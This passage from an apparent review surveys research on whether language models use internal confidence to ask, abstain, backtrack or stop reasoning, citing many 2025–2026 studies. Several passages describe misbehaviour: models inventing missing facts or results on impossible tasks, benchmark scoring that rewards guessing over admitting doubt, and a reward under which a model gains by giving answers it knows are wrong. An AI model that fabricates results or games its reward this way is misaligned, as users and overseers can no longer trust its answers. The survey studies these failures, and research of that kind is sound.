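The models' monitoring was also weak. Adding similar-looking pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but barely changed the elicited uncertainty. Entropy distinguished right from wrong placements with an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.66, so a model that asked a question whenever its entropy was high would still have missed many of its errors. The low rate of questions on the most uncertain turns still suggests a control failure, although the uncertainty was measured with a separate prompt and may not have been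 present in the same form when the model acted.

Users can be worse off when a model doesn't express its doubts. In a study with 210 people, those who saw only the model's usual message accepted 78% of its wrong placements. The share fell to 36% when the message described the chosen piece precisely and expressed doubt on the turns the researchers knew to be wrong. However, these warnings could do more harm than good when the model's own entropy determined where they appeared.

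### Frontier models that ask too often

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, found the opposite tendency. Their tasks come in pairs that contain the same kind of uncertainty, but the model needs to do something about it in only one of the two. Suppose a group is choosing an apartment and one person's preference between two options is unknown. The model should choose an apartment if the same one is best either way, and ask about the preference if it would change the choice. In other pairs, the request may be impossible, and the model should then propose changing a constraint. A program computes the right decision for each task.

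GPT-6 Astra made the right decision on 92.6% of 4,320 tasks, and on both tasks in 85.6% of pairs. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on tasks where it should have acted. Half the tasks called for action, so it was right on about 86% of those and 99% of the rest. Claude 5 Sonnet made 551 errors, 468 of them failures to act.

The study did not measure the models' confidence, so these errors do not show that the models ignored it. To recognise that a question is unnecessary, a model must work out that one option is best in every case. A model that failed to find that option could have asked because it was unsure.

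Some of the errors also came from the prompt. In another set of 540 pairs, matched on selected features that might give the answer away, Astra got both members right 76.7% of the time. This rose to 98.3% on the same tasks when the prompt spelled out what the reply had to contain, and Claude 5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro also improved. A clearer prompt would not so easily remove a fixed tendency to ask too much.

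### Impossible tasks and empty evidence

An agent may also discover partway through a task that it cannot finish it. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) altered tasks in two agent benchmarks so that something essential was missing or contradictory. In one task, the agent is asked to recover eleven records when only five ever existed. It should stop and report the problem rather than invent a result.

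In 64 such tasks on a computer terminal, GPT-5.5 identified the true obstacle in 54 but gave a fully correct response in only 26. The evidence of recognition comes from the agent's own record of its work rather than from a probe. But a fully correct response required the agent to stop, file the report itself, give the right reason and avoid fabrication, so the difference of 44 percentage points includes failures to meet the reporting rules as well as failures to stop. In another baseline evaluation on the same tasks, the difference was 22 points.

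Changing the software around the model also had a large effect. An automated search revised the prompts and control flow without changing the model's weights, and the share of full correct responses rose from 45% to 94% on the tasks that guided the search. After a similar search on customer-service tasks, performance on new impossible tasks stayed at 25%, while the share of new solvable tasks that the agent completed fell from 59% to 28%. Too much caution does not explain the fall, because the agent did not wrongly abandon any of these solvable tasks.

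Misleading evidence can make a model answer when it should decline. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 leading models whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days, which is close to a coin flip. The models could give a probability, search the web, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. They gave a probability 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question, and 54.0% when they also saw a panel of market indicators. Yet the average distance of their stated probabilities from 50% rose only from 4.7 to 7.7 percentage points.

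Aggarwal concludes that the models' decisions to act do not follow their beliefs. But the measure counts any probability as a commitment, even though an answer of 52% also tells the reader that the outcome is unpredictable. When Aggarwal counted only probabilities at least 15 points away from 50%, the commitment rate with the full panel fell from 54.0% to 7.5%. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the panel changed the form of the reply than that it made the models commit to a guess.

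In a second experiment, a full panel led the models to give a probability more often than a sparse one did, even when its figures were invented. They gave one on 24.5% of questions with the sparse panel, 37.6% with the full panel and 36.8% when every figure on the full panel was invented. Three Claude models produced most of this effect, giving a probability 1.4% of the time with the sparse panel and 40.3% with either full panel. Four of the other models never gave one under any panel, and three almost always did.

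Models often decided differently when they were first asked for a judgement. When Aggarwal told them to classify the question before acting, the share of replies that gave a probability under the full panel fell from 54.0% to 10.2%. An instruction of similar length to be thorough lowered it only to 47.6%. Once a model had called a question unpredictable, it gave a probability only 0.4% of the time. Cheng and colleagues found that asking whether a tool was necessary changed the subsequent decision on 18% to 49% of questions. A written judgement becomes part of the text the model continues from, so it can guide the next step. Neither result shows that models make the same judgement when nobody asks for it.

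## Checking, backtracking and stopping in reasoning models

Reasoning models often write such judgements without being asked. They write out long working, called a trace, before giving a final answer, and a trace may reach a possible answer several times. If the model then writes "Wait", it usually rechecks its work, and if it writes "Alternatively", it usually tries another approach. A special marker ends the trace. Researchers call both rechecking and changing approach "backtracking".

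Internal confidence could control all three choices. High confidence in the current answer would make the end marker more likely, doubt about the answer would favour "Wait", and doubt about the method would favour "Alternatively". But doubt is not always a reason to continue. Suppose the current answer is right with probability $c$. A further check corrects a wrong answer with probability $f$, spoils a right one with probability $b$, and costs a fraction $k$ of the value of a right answer. Checking pays when

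$$(1-c)f - cb > k$$

With $f = 0.3$, $b = 0.01$ and $k = 0.02$, checking is worthwhile at a confidence of 0.6, where the left side is 0.114, but not at 0.95, where it is 0.0055. If the model cannot solve the problem, $f$ is zero and checking is never worthwhile, however low the confidence. A model with good control would therefore stop when it is confident, and also when more work is unlikely to help.

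### Stopping after a right answer

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's activations can be used to predict if an answer partway through a reasoning trace is correct. They split each trace into sections at words such as "wait", "alternatively" and "double-check", and merged any section without an answer into a neighbour that had one. Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted each section's answer and compared it with the correct one. The researchers then trained a small network to predict, from the last layer's activations at the end of each section, whether its answer was right.

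The study covered six open models, three mathematics datasets and a set of logic puzzles. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1, the AUROC was 0.80 to 0.84 on mathematics and 0.67 on logic. Across all models and datasets, the ECE was between 0.01 and 0.14. A probe trained on GSM8K reached an AUROC of 0.80 on MATH, a harder mathematics dataset, but only 0.56 on the logic puzzles.

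The probe could also predict correctness before the answer appeared, though less well. On MATH, its accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a section and 79% at its peak. These accuracies are weak evidence on their own, because about 77% of the answers were right, so calling every answer right would be about as accurate as the probe at its peak.

The researchers then cut off each MATH trace at the first answer whose probe score passed a threshold. A threshold of 0.85 saved 24% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% with no loss of accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of answers gave an accuracy of about 82.5%, compared with 87.4% for the probe at the same number of tokens.

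The token savings suggest that the model has a confidence signal it doesn't use, since it kept writing when its activations already contained enough information to stop safely. But a trained probe may be able to extract information that the model itself can't use. The same savings could also arise if the model did use its confidence, but only loosely, or if it stopped only when it was almost certain.

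The extra checking could also be a habit from training. In Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, three 32-billion-parameter models gave only one distinct answer in 84% to 89% of their traces, yet stated it about five to nine times on average. But the amount of checking varied. In traces with three or more distinct answers, the models stated an answer 17 to 27 times on average, far more often than the additional answers alone would require.

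Alternatively, the checking may be worth the added length. If training rewarded right answers and did not penalise length, $k$ would be zero, and in the example above a check would be worthwhile even at a confidence of 0.95. Revision can help. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that reason in their activations instead of in text. Accuracy was 34% higher on questions where the model switched from one leading answer to another, and 52% of the switches ended at the right answer. The accuracy comparison is between different questions, so it does not show how much the switching improved accuracy.

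### What triggers a change of course

Steering experiments can test whether doubt causes backtracking. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, had GPT-4o label sentences in traces from three R1-Distill models. The labels included abandoning the current approach and expressing certainty or doubt. For each label, the researchers averaged the activations over the labelled sentences and the token before each one, then subtracted the overall average to get a steering direction. On 50 new tasks, adding a direction produced more of the corresponding behaviour and subtracting it produced less. But the labels were based on wording, so even the "uncertainty" direction could control a way of writing without representing doubt about the answer.

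Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found that the direction most effective at inducing backtracking in R1-Distill-Llama-8B came from activations 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually near the start of the previous sentence. A direction computed from the original Llama 3.1 8B's activations on the same traces worked about as well. Adding it increased the use of "wait" and "hmm" in the reasoning model but not in the original model. The direction did not directly raise the logits of "wait" or "but", so it does more than promote those words.

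It is unclear what the direction represents. It was active through much of the text, sometimes without any backtracking, and the model sometimes backtracked when the direction was inactive. Adding random noise to the activations also made the model write "wait" more often, while the text remained coherent. The noise might disrupt the model's work, prompting it to recheck, but the researchers did not test this. They suggest that the direction is one of several triggers for backtracking.

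Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues tested this more directly, using a direction derived from stated confidence rather than backtracking. Wherever a trace stated an answer, they added the start of a sentence rating the answer from 0 to 9 and read the model's rating from the probabilities of the digits. The direction is the average difference in activations between 100 high and 100 low ratings. They then removed the rating prompt and steered the model along this direction at the end of the sentence that stated the answer. In a second experiment, they started at an answer that was not the last in the trace and kept steering for the rest of the trace.

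| Model | Chance of a backtracking word next: direction added | Direction subtracted | Number of further answers stated: direction added | Direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B Think | −22 points | +36 points | −6.2 | +6.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | −22 points | +42 points | −2.0 | +4.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | −34 points | +40 points | −4.4 | +3.3 |

On average, continued steering towards confidence shortened the rest of the trace by 1,323 tokens, and steering away from it added 2,511, with little change in accuracy.

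The researchers built a second direction from the difference between final answers and earlier ones. It changed backtracking about as much as the confidence direction did, but had little effect on stated confidence. Ratings differed by 0.6 to 1.2 points between adding and subtracting it, compared with 4.3 to 6.1 points for the confidence direction. In Olmo, the tokens most closely tied to the second direction include the start of the end marker, while those for the confidence direction include "flawless" and "questionable". The confidence direction therefore seems to affect backtracking through something other than word choice.

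This is good evidence for the third claim, that changing the signal changes the choice. It is less certain that the signal estimates correctness, because the direction comes from ratings, and Kumaran found that ratings track commitment more closely than correctness.

Steering also doesn't show how much models normally rely on this direction. Without steering, the correlation between activation along it and stopping was 0.49 in Olmo and 0.64 in Qwen, but there was no correlation in R1-Distill-Qwen. Models sometimes stopped without sounding confident, after remarking on how long they had spent. Adding a confident restatement of the answer to the written trace made models end their reasoning soon afterwards more often than steering a single token did. A neutral restatement had 39% to 67% of the effect of a confident one.

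Some of the checking seems to be worth the extra tokens. When Cheng and colleagues steered models gently towards confidence from the start, traces became 8% to 20% shorter, but average accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points. Olmo's accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. When they started steering only after 5,000 tokens, average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, but traces were only 3% to 10% shorter.

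### Trace length as a sign of doubt

If doubt prolongs reasoning, longer traces should end in wrong answers more often. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, found this pattern in models derived from Qwen2.5. In one, OpenThinker2-32B, trace length separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.73 across ten datasets. In every model they tested, length predicted correctness about as well as the model's stated confidence, and combining the two usually worked better than using either alone.

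Harder problems need more working, so wrong answers could have longer traces even if the model is not uncertain. But length still predicted correctness among problems of similar rated difficulty. *ShorterBetter* (2025) gives stronger evidence because it compares responses to the same problem. It sampled ten responses per problem from two small R1-Distill models, and the wrong responses were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for one model and 5,910 for the other. Even so, a mistake could lengthen a trace by making the later steps harder, without the model estimating its own correctness.

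Devic and colleagues found that length became useful only after training for reasoning, and that counting words such as "maybe" worked almost as well as measuring length. They concluded that such words, after which the text could continue in several ways, are a key part of the explanation. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, disputes both points. On the open-ended mathematics problems in MATH-500, the average AUROC of length was 0.87 with reasoning and 0.88 without it. The best result came from Gemma 3 27B, which had no reasoning training. On multiple-choice questions, the AUROC of length was only 0.52 to 0.80. Althoubi attributes the disagreement to the type of question, since Devic and colleagues mostly used questions whose answers vary little in length.

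Counts of words such as "maybe" and "wait" scored 0.81 for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, but only 0.47 after Althoubi controlled for length. These words may therefore be more common in wrong answers mainly because wrong answers are longer. Length also lost more accuracy than any other signal when applied to new datasets.

The length of a reasoning trace is a poor predictor of whether any single answer is correct. In *U-Space* (2026), the median wrong trace was 1.3 to 4.8 times as long as the median right one, but the two distributions overlapped substantially. The way uncertainty changes over a trace may add information. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, features such as the slope of the uncertainty predicted correctness with an AUROC of up to 0.81. These results support only the second claim, that a signal of doubt is correlated with the amount of reasoning.

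### Persisting with hopeless problems

Low confidence may be a reason to give up, so a long failed attempt can also be a control failure. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) compared people and models on the same problems. Visual puzzles that took people longer also tended to produce longer model traces. But on a given puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while models' failed attempts had longer traces than their successful ones. Wang suggests that people abandon some unpromising attempts early. Each model tried each puzzle only once, so the failed and successful traces compared on a puzzle came from different models. On a test of relational reasoning, whether the models' failed or successful traces were longer depended on the analysis.

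Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Before You Fail*, trained a linear classifier on four models' activations at the last token of mathematics contest problems, before any reasoning began. On held-out problems, it was 97% to 99% accurate at predicting whether the model would succeed. Among the problems they solved, the models used 1.5 to 2 times as many tokens on those closer to the classifier's boundary, so their effort increased with the predicted difficulty. But they did not give up when failure was likely, and reasoned at length about problems they would fail.

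The researchers acknowledge that the classifier may only have recognised hard problems. They also mixed contests of very different difficulty, so part of the classifier's accuracy could come from recognising the contest. They used either this classifier or the balance of confident and doubtful phrases in the trace to identify likely failures, which they stopped early, asking for a short outline instead. This cut token use by 63% to 94% while largely preserving accuracy.

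Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave five models mathematics problems that had no answer because information was missing or contradictory, and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. The models did so on 17% to 54% of the problems. On the rest, they either invented the missing information or kept reasoning until they reached the limit of 10,000 tokens.

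The researchers interrupted the failed traces and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the traces that had reached the limit, the model correctly declined to answer at least once. It could often explain the flaw too, but the prompt asking for an explanation told it the problem was unanswerable. By the end of the trace, probes distinguished answerable from unanswerable problems with over 80% accuracy in most cases, though the model may already have written about the flaw by then.

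Liu and colleagues conclude that the models recognised the flaw but failed to act. But their measurements suggest that recognition was also weaker in the failures. When interrupted, models gave "I don't know" less often and with lower probability in failed traces than in traces that ended in a correct refusal. Poor monitoring may explain part of the failure. The signal was still good enough to improve decisions. A method that monitored activations and intervened when they indicated a flaw raised correct refusals by 24 to 53 percentage points, while accuracy on answerable problems changed by between −2.5 and +0.7 points.

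### Finding the step that went wrong

A model that backtracks must also locate the error. Subhnil and colleagues took reasoning traces with wrong answers from the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models and restarted them from many points to test whether new continuations could still reach the right answer. In some traces, almost no continuation that started after a certain step reached it.

A probe trained to predict the final result had an AUROC of 0.81, only slightly better than the 0.77 to 0.78 of a classifier based on features of the text. In the larger model, the probe rated 81% of the traces ruined by a single step as more likely right than wrong, compared with 47% of the wrong traces that remained recoverable throughout. Finding the faulty step was harder. No single probe did better than a rule that guessed a late step from the length of the trace, although an average of five probes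 did in one of two training set-ups.

The labels for the faulty steps were noisy because they came from only 4 to 16 restarts at each point. For about half of the traces, the activations recorded for the last step came from an earlier one. The result therefore puts a limit on what these probes can find but doesn't show that the model can't find more. A model could also find an error by rereading its working, even if it hadn't marked the faulty step when it wrote it.

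## How training links confidence to behaviour

A model that could spot its own errors might still give wrong answers if training had never rewarded it for declining to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this is the usual situation. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a 20% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and abstaining earns 0. Guessing scores higher on average at any confidence above zero, so a model that maximises its score should never abstain, however well it can spot its own errors.

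In the 100-question example, the model scores 60 if it answers everything. If it declines the 50 questions on which its confidence is 0.3, it makes 5 errors instead of 40, but its score drops to 45. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and HLE, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but its scale may rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

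Training for such scores would discourage abstention without removing the confidence signal. The model could still use its confidence to choose between possible answers, but training would not reward using it to decide whether to answer. This would produce a knowing-doing gap even in a model with excellent monitoring.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) supports the argument with an experiment. It used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents in the prompt. In reinforcement learning, the model tries each question several times, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. When a right answer earned 1 and anything else earned −1, the model's accuracy rose from 48.8% to 60.3%, but its abstention rate fell from 7.7% to 0.2%.

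### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions rest on a false premise, some have no known answer, and others omit a necessary fact, such as a dog's weight in a question about how much medicine to give it. A smaller language model judged whether each reply abstained and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

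Two reasoning models abstained on unanswerable questions 24% less on average than the models they were built from. One was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on DeepSeek R1's output, and the other was s1.1, based on Qwen 2.5 32B. They also abstained less on mathematics and science questions, the subjects that reasoning training targets. When s1.1 had more tokens for reasoning, its accuracy rose, but its abstention rate stayed flat or fell.

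Both models learned by imitating reasoning traces, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of rewarding right answers. The Tülu 3 series gives more direct evidence because it has a public checkpoint from each stage of training. Training to imitate good replies and training on human preferences generally improved abstention, except on questions with missing context. The final stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, reduced abstention.

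The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their traces and then gave a definite answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found that counting these doubts as abstentions produced more false alarms on answerable questions. Much of the doubt was not specific to unanswerable questions, so answering despite it may not be a control failure. A prompt describing when to abstain improved abstention without a large increase in false alarms, which suggests that the models had some ability they were not using.

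These models date from 2024 and early 2025. In a later paper, *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 with R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built from the same base, and also found less abstention after reasoning training. On their main test, V3 declined 58.4% of unanswerable questions and R1 declined 52.2%. On another test, Abstain-QA, the rates were 31.2% and 9.1%. R1 also declined fewer answerable questions, but on both tests the gap between its rates for unanswerable and answerable questions was smaller than V3's, so it had also become less selective about which questions it declined.

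More recent models vary widely in how often they give a probability for an unpredictable event. In Aggarwal's test of 12 leading models, this rate did not follow general ability. None of the models declined any of the 864 questions that could be answered from the data in the prompt, so those that declined unpredictable questions were not just declining everything. However, the distinction was easy to see, because the answerable questions asked about the present and the unpredictable ones about the future.

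### Telling a better signal from a habit of declining

A model can abstain more because its monitoring improves, because its confidence influences its decisions more strongly, or because it becomes more likely to decline at any level of confidence. In the rule that Kumaran and colleagues fitted to abstention, a stronger influence of confidence makes the confidence coefficient $\beta_C$ more negative, while a general tendency to decline raises the constant $\beta_0$. Better monitoring makes confidence separate right answers from wrong ones more accurately, but it need not change either number.

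| What changes | AUROC of confidence when the model must answer | Abstention at low confidence | Abstention at high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better signal | Rises | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Stronger link | Unchanged | Rises | Falls |
| Habit of declining | Unchanged | Rises | Rises |

To fill in this table, researchers could repeat Kumaran and colleagues' first two phases before and after training. If they have only the abstention rates for wrong and right answers, $w_1$ and $w_0$, they can still separate selectivity from habit with

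$$d' = z(w_1) - z(w_0)$$

where $z$ converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. If a model declines more of everything, both terms rise and $d'$ can stay the same. But $d'$ cannot show whether an improvement comes from the signal or from its link to action.

Agreement between a model's self-assessment and its results is a poor substitute for $d'$. A model that is right 90% of the time and always claims to know the answer reaches 90% agreement without monitoring anything. Among the commercial models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash had the highest agreement (90.7%) but the lowest $d'$ (0.68). After training on self-assessment, the much less accurate Qwen2.5 3B reached a $d'$ of 1.02, the highest of all the models tested.

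Even a real improvement in $d'$ or AUROC may come from recognising hard questions rather than from self-knowledge. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) compared 20 models on six benchmarks. On knowledge questions, the models' confidence mostly reflected a shared estimate of how hard each question was, and the models could not predict which questions they would answer better than other models.

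### From delegating to reporting confidence

If a model already has a confidence signal, training it to use the signal for one purpose might also help it use the signal for another. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models*, a 2026 study of Llama 3.1 8B, tested this with two tasks. In one, the model stated its confidence about a multiple-choice question. The researchers compared this rating with the model's uncertainty over the answer options, measured in a separate pass where the model answered directly. In the other, a Delegate Game, the model chose whether to answer or defer.

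Before any training on these tasks, the base model's stated confidence matched its answer uncertainty better than chance. The match improved after general training to follow instructions and after fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

Training on the Delegate Game also improved the confidence reports, although the training labels were only "answer" or "delegate". Learning to recognise difficult questions could explain this, since that skill would help with both tasks. A general habit of delegating would not, because it would not make the ratings follow uncertainty from question to question.

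The researchers then found that, after training, the activations behind the model's confidence reports held more linearly readable information about its answer uncertainty. The directions for reported confidence also aligned with those for certainty about the answer. Intervening on these directions changed the confidence reports but largely preserved accuracy, so the change did not come from damaging the model's ability to answer.

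This causal evidence covers what the model reports, but not whether it delegates. *Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* tested delegation in a larger model and found directions that tracked uncertainty in the answer logits. The same directions carried over to new datasets, to stated confidence and to delegation. Steering along them changed how the model delegated, while removing them had weaker and less consistent effects. The directions can therefore influence delegation, but the model does not depend on them alone.

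Together, the two studies suggest that training can connect an existing signal to new uses. They do not show that the signal is accurate, because both define it by the model's own uncertainty rather than by whether its answers are right. A model's reports could match its uncertainty perfectly even if it were confidently wrong.

*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) found that training improved calibration and discrimination on new subjects, but the gains did not reliably carry over to other kinds of confidence task. Training on several kinds of task at once partly solved this.

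### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to give both an answer and a confidence $q$. With $y = 1$ for a right answer and $y = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

The squared term penalises confidence in wrong answers and doubt about right ones. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

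$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$$

This is highest when $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. At $p = 0.2$, an honest report of 0.2 scores 0.04 on average, while a report of 0.9 scores −0.45. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also scores highest by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Not every calibration penalty has this property. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest report at $p = 0.2$ would earn about −0.30, but a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero would earn 0. The model could then gain by giving answers it knew to be wrong.

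Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on questions from HotpotQA that require several facts, and removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the prompts. They then tested it on six other datasets covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | New tasks: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
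| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward with calibration term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The calibration term greatly improved the stated confidence with almost no loss of accuracy. But on HotpotQA, the model rewarded only for right answers already had a useful signal in the token probabilities of its answers (AUROC 0.72), although its stated confidence was no better than guessing. Much of the improvement on HotpotQA may therefore come from better reporting rather than better monitoring. On the new tasks, the calibrated model's reports (0.68) did better than the other model's token probabilities (0.60), which is harder to explain by better reporting alone.

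The reward mattered more for calibration than asking the model to write an analysis of its uncertainty. Without the analysis, the calibrated model's expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the analysis to the model trained solely for right answers lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Training on mathematics gave more mixed results. The calibration term cut the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 and raised the AUROC from 0.47 to 0.67, but a separate classifier reached 0.78. Training the model first on 500 examples of how to analyse uncertainty let it match the classifier, but its accuracy on new tasks was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for the model trained only to answer correctly.

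None of this shows a stronger link between confidence and action, because the models always had to answer. An outside program improved accuracy by using the ratings, for instance by giving more weight to confident answers when it combined several attempts, but that doesn't show whether the models themselves would abstain more selectively.

### Rewarding abstention

Wei and colleagues' main method, TruthRL, directly rewards abstaining. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 50%. Because training compares several responses to the same question, "I don't know" scores above average when most of the model's attempts are wrong and below average when most are right. Whether training favours abstaining therefore depends on the model's own success rate on the question rather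 than on a fixed label.

| Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, with documents | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| No credit for abstaining | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Compared with the model that got no credit for abstaining, TruthRL gave 3.7 percentage points fewer right answers and 20.1 points fewer wrong ones. If the two models would have been equally accurate without abstaining, TruthRL withheld about 51% of its wrong answers and 6% of its right ones. This is strong evidence of selective control, although the comparison is approximate because the models were trained separately.

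Raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 also had roughly the expected effect. The change raises the confidence above which answering is rational from 50% to 75%. Abstention rose from 24.0% to 33.7%, and about 63% of the additional answers withheld would have been right, which is consistent with the model's confidence in them lying between the two thresholds. Wei and colleagues call the higher reward suboptimal, but their truthfulness score subtracts wrong answers from right ones and gives abstention no credit, so it favours the scheme with the same values, in which the reward for abstaining is 0.

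The Llama model trained with TruthRL only on CRAG was also selective on other factual questions. Its error rate fell from 50.7% to 24.9% on Natural Questions and from 49.0% to 14.9% on HotpotQA, while its accuracy rose on both. It abstained on only 2.7% of GSM8K's mathematics problems and got 12.7% wrong. It had not learned to decline all unfamiliar questions, but there is little sign that it recognised its mathematical errors.

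Training with a method called R-Tuning can produce a general habit of declining. Wei and colleagues took the questions that a model had failed in all 256 attempts, labelled them "I don't know" and trained the model to imitate the labels. On GSM8K, the resulting model gave wrong answers only 6.4% of the time, half as often as TruthRL, so it would look like the better model if judged by error rate alone. But it declined 91.3% of the problems and solved only 2.4%.

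### Learning which questions have no answer

Abstain-R1 also rewards abstention, but only on unanswerable questions. Liang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. When a question was unanswerable, the model received a reward of 0.3 for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what was missing. When a question was answerable, it received 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know".

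The penalty for abstaining on answerable questions makes abstaining score lower than a wrong guess, which encourages the model to guess even when it has no idea of the answer. The reward can teach a model to detect missing information, but it discourages the model from using its confidence to decide whether to answer.

| Qwen2.5 3B on Abstain-Test | Declined, unanswerable | Declined, answerable | Accuracy on answerable |
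|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.4% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| Trained without the penalty | 82.4% | 36.2% | 46.1% |
| Trained with the penalty (Abstain-R1) | 68.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |

If unanswerable questions are the ones a model should decline, the two trained models have almost the same $d'$ (1.28 without the penalty and 1.30 with it). The penalty made the model less likely to decline but hardly changed how well it distinguished unanswerable questions from answerable ones.

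Prompting achieved much of this improvement without training. With five worked examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, the original model declined 59.2% of unanswerable questions and 23.2% of answerable ones. The model seems to have already had some ability to recognise unanswerable questions, but did not use it by default. Part of the increase may also have come from the examples showing the required format, because a refusal counted only if "I don't know" appeared in a box.

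Training helped less on unfamiliar tests. On Abstain-QA, the refusal rate rose from 30.0% to 40.1% for unanswerable questions and from 15.3% to 16.8% for answerable ones. On SelfAware, it rose from 82.3% to 91.4% for unanswerable questions, but Liang and colleagues did not report the rate for answerable ones, so the gain could reflect a greater general tendency to decline.

Aggarwal's training experiment shows another way to get a misleading result. A model with 3 billion parameters was trained on 540 synthetic cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers, and learned to decline unpredictable questions. It declined all of the original questions about share prices, and the behaviour carried over to cryptocurrency, sport and weather. But in those last three areas, every unpredictable question contained the word "will" and no answerable one did, so a model could have scored perfectly by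 declining every question with that word in it.

Aggarwal therefore added answerable questions about the future, and the model wrongly declined only 2 of 72, so it was not simply declining every question about the future. But when the reply format left no room for reasoning, the model often stopped declining, and in one run of a variant of the training it gave a probability for all 48 unpredictable questions.
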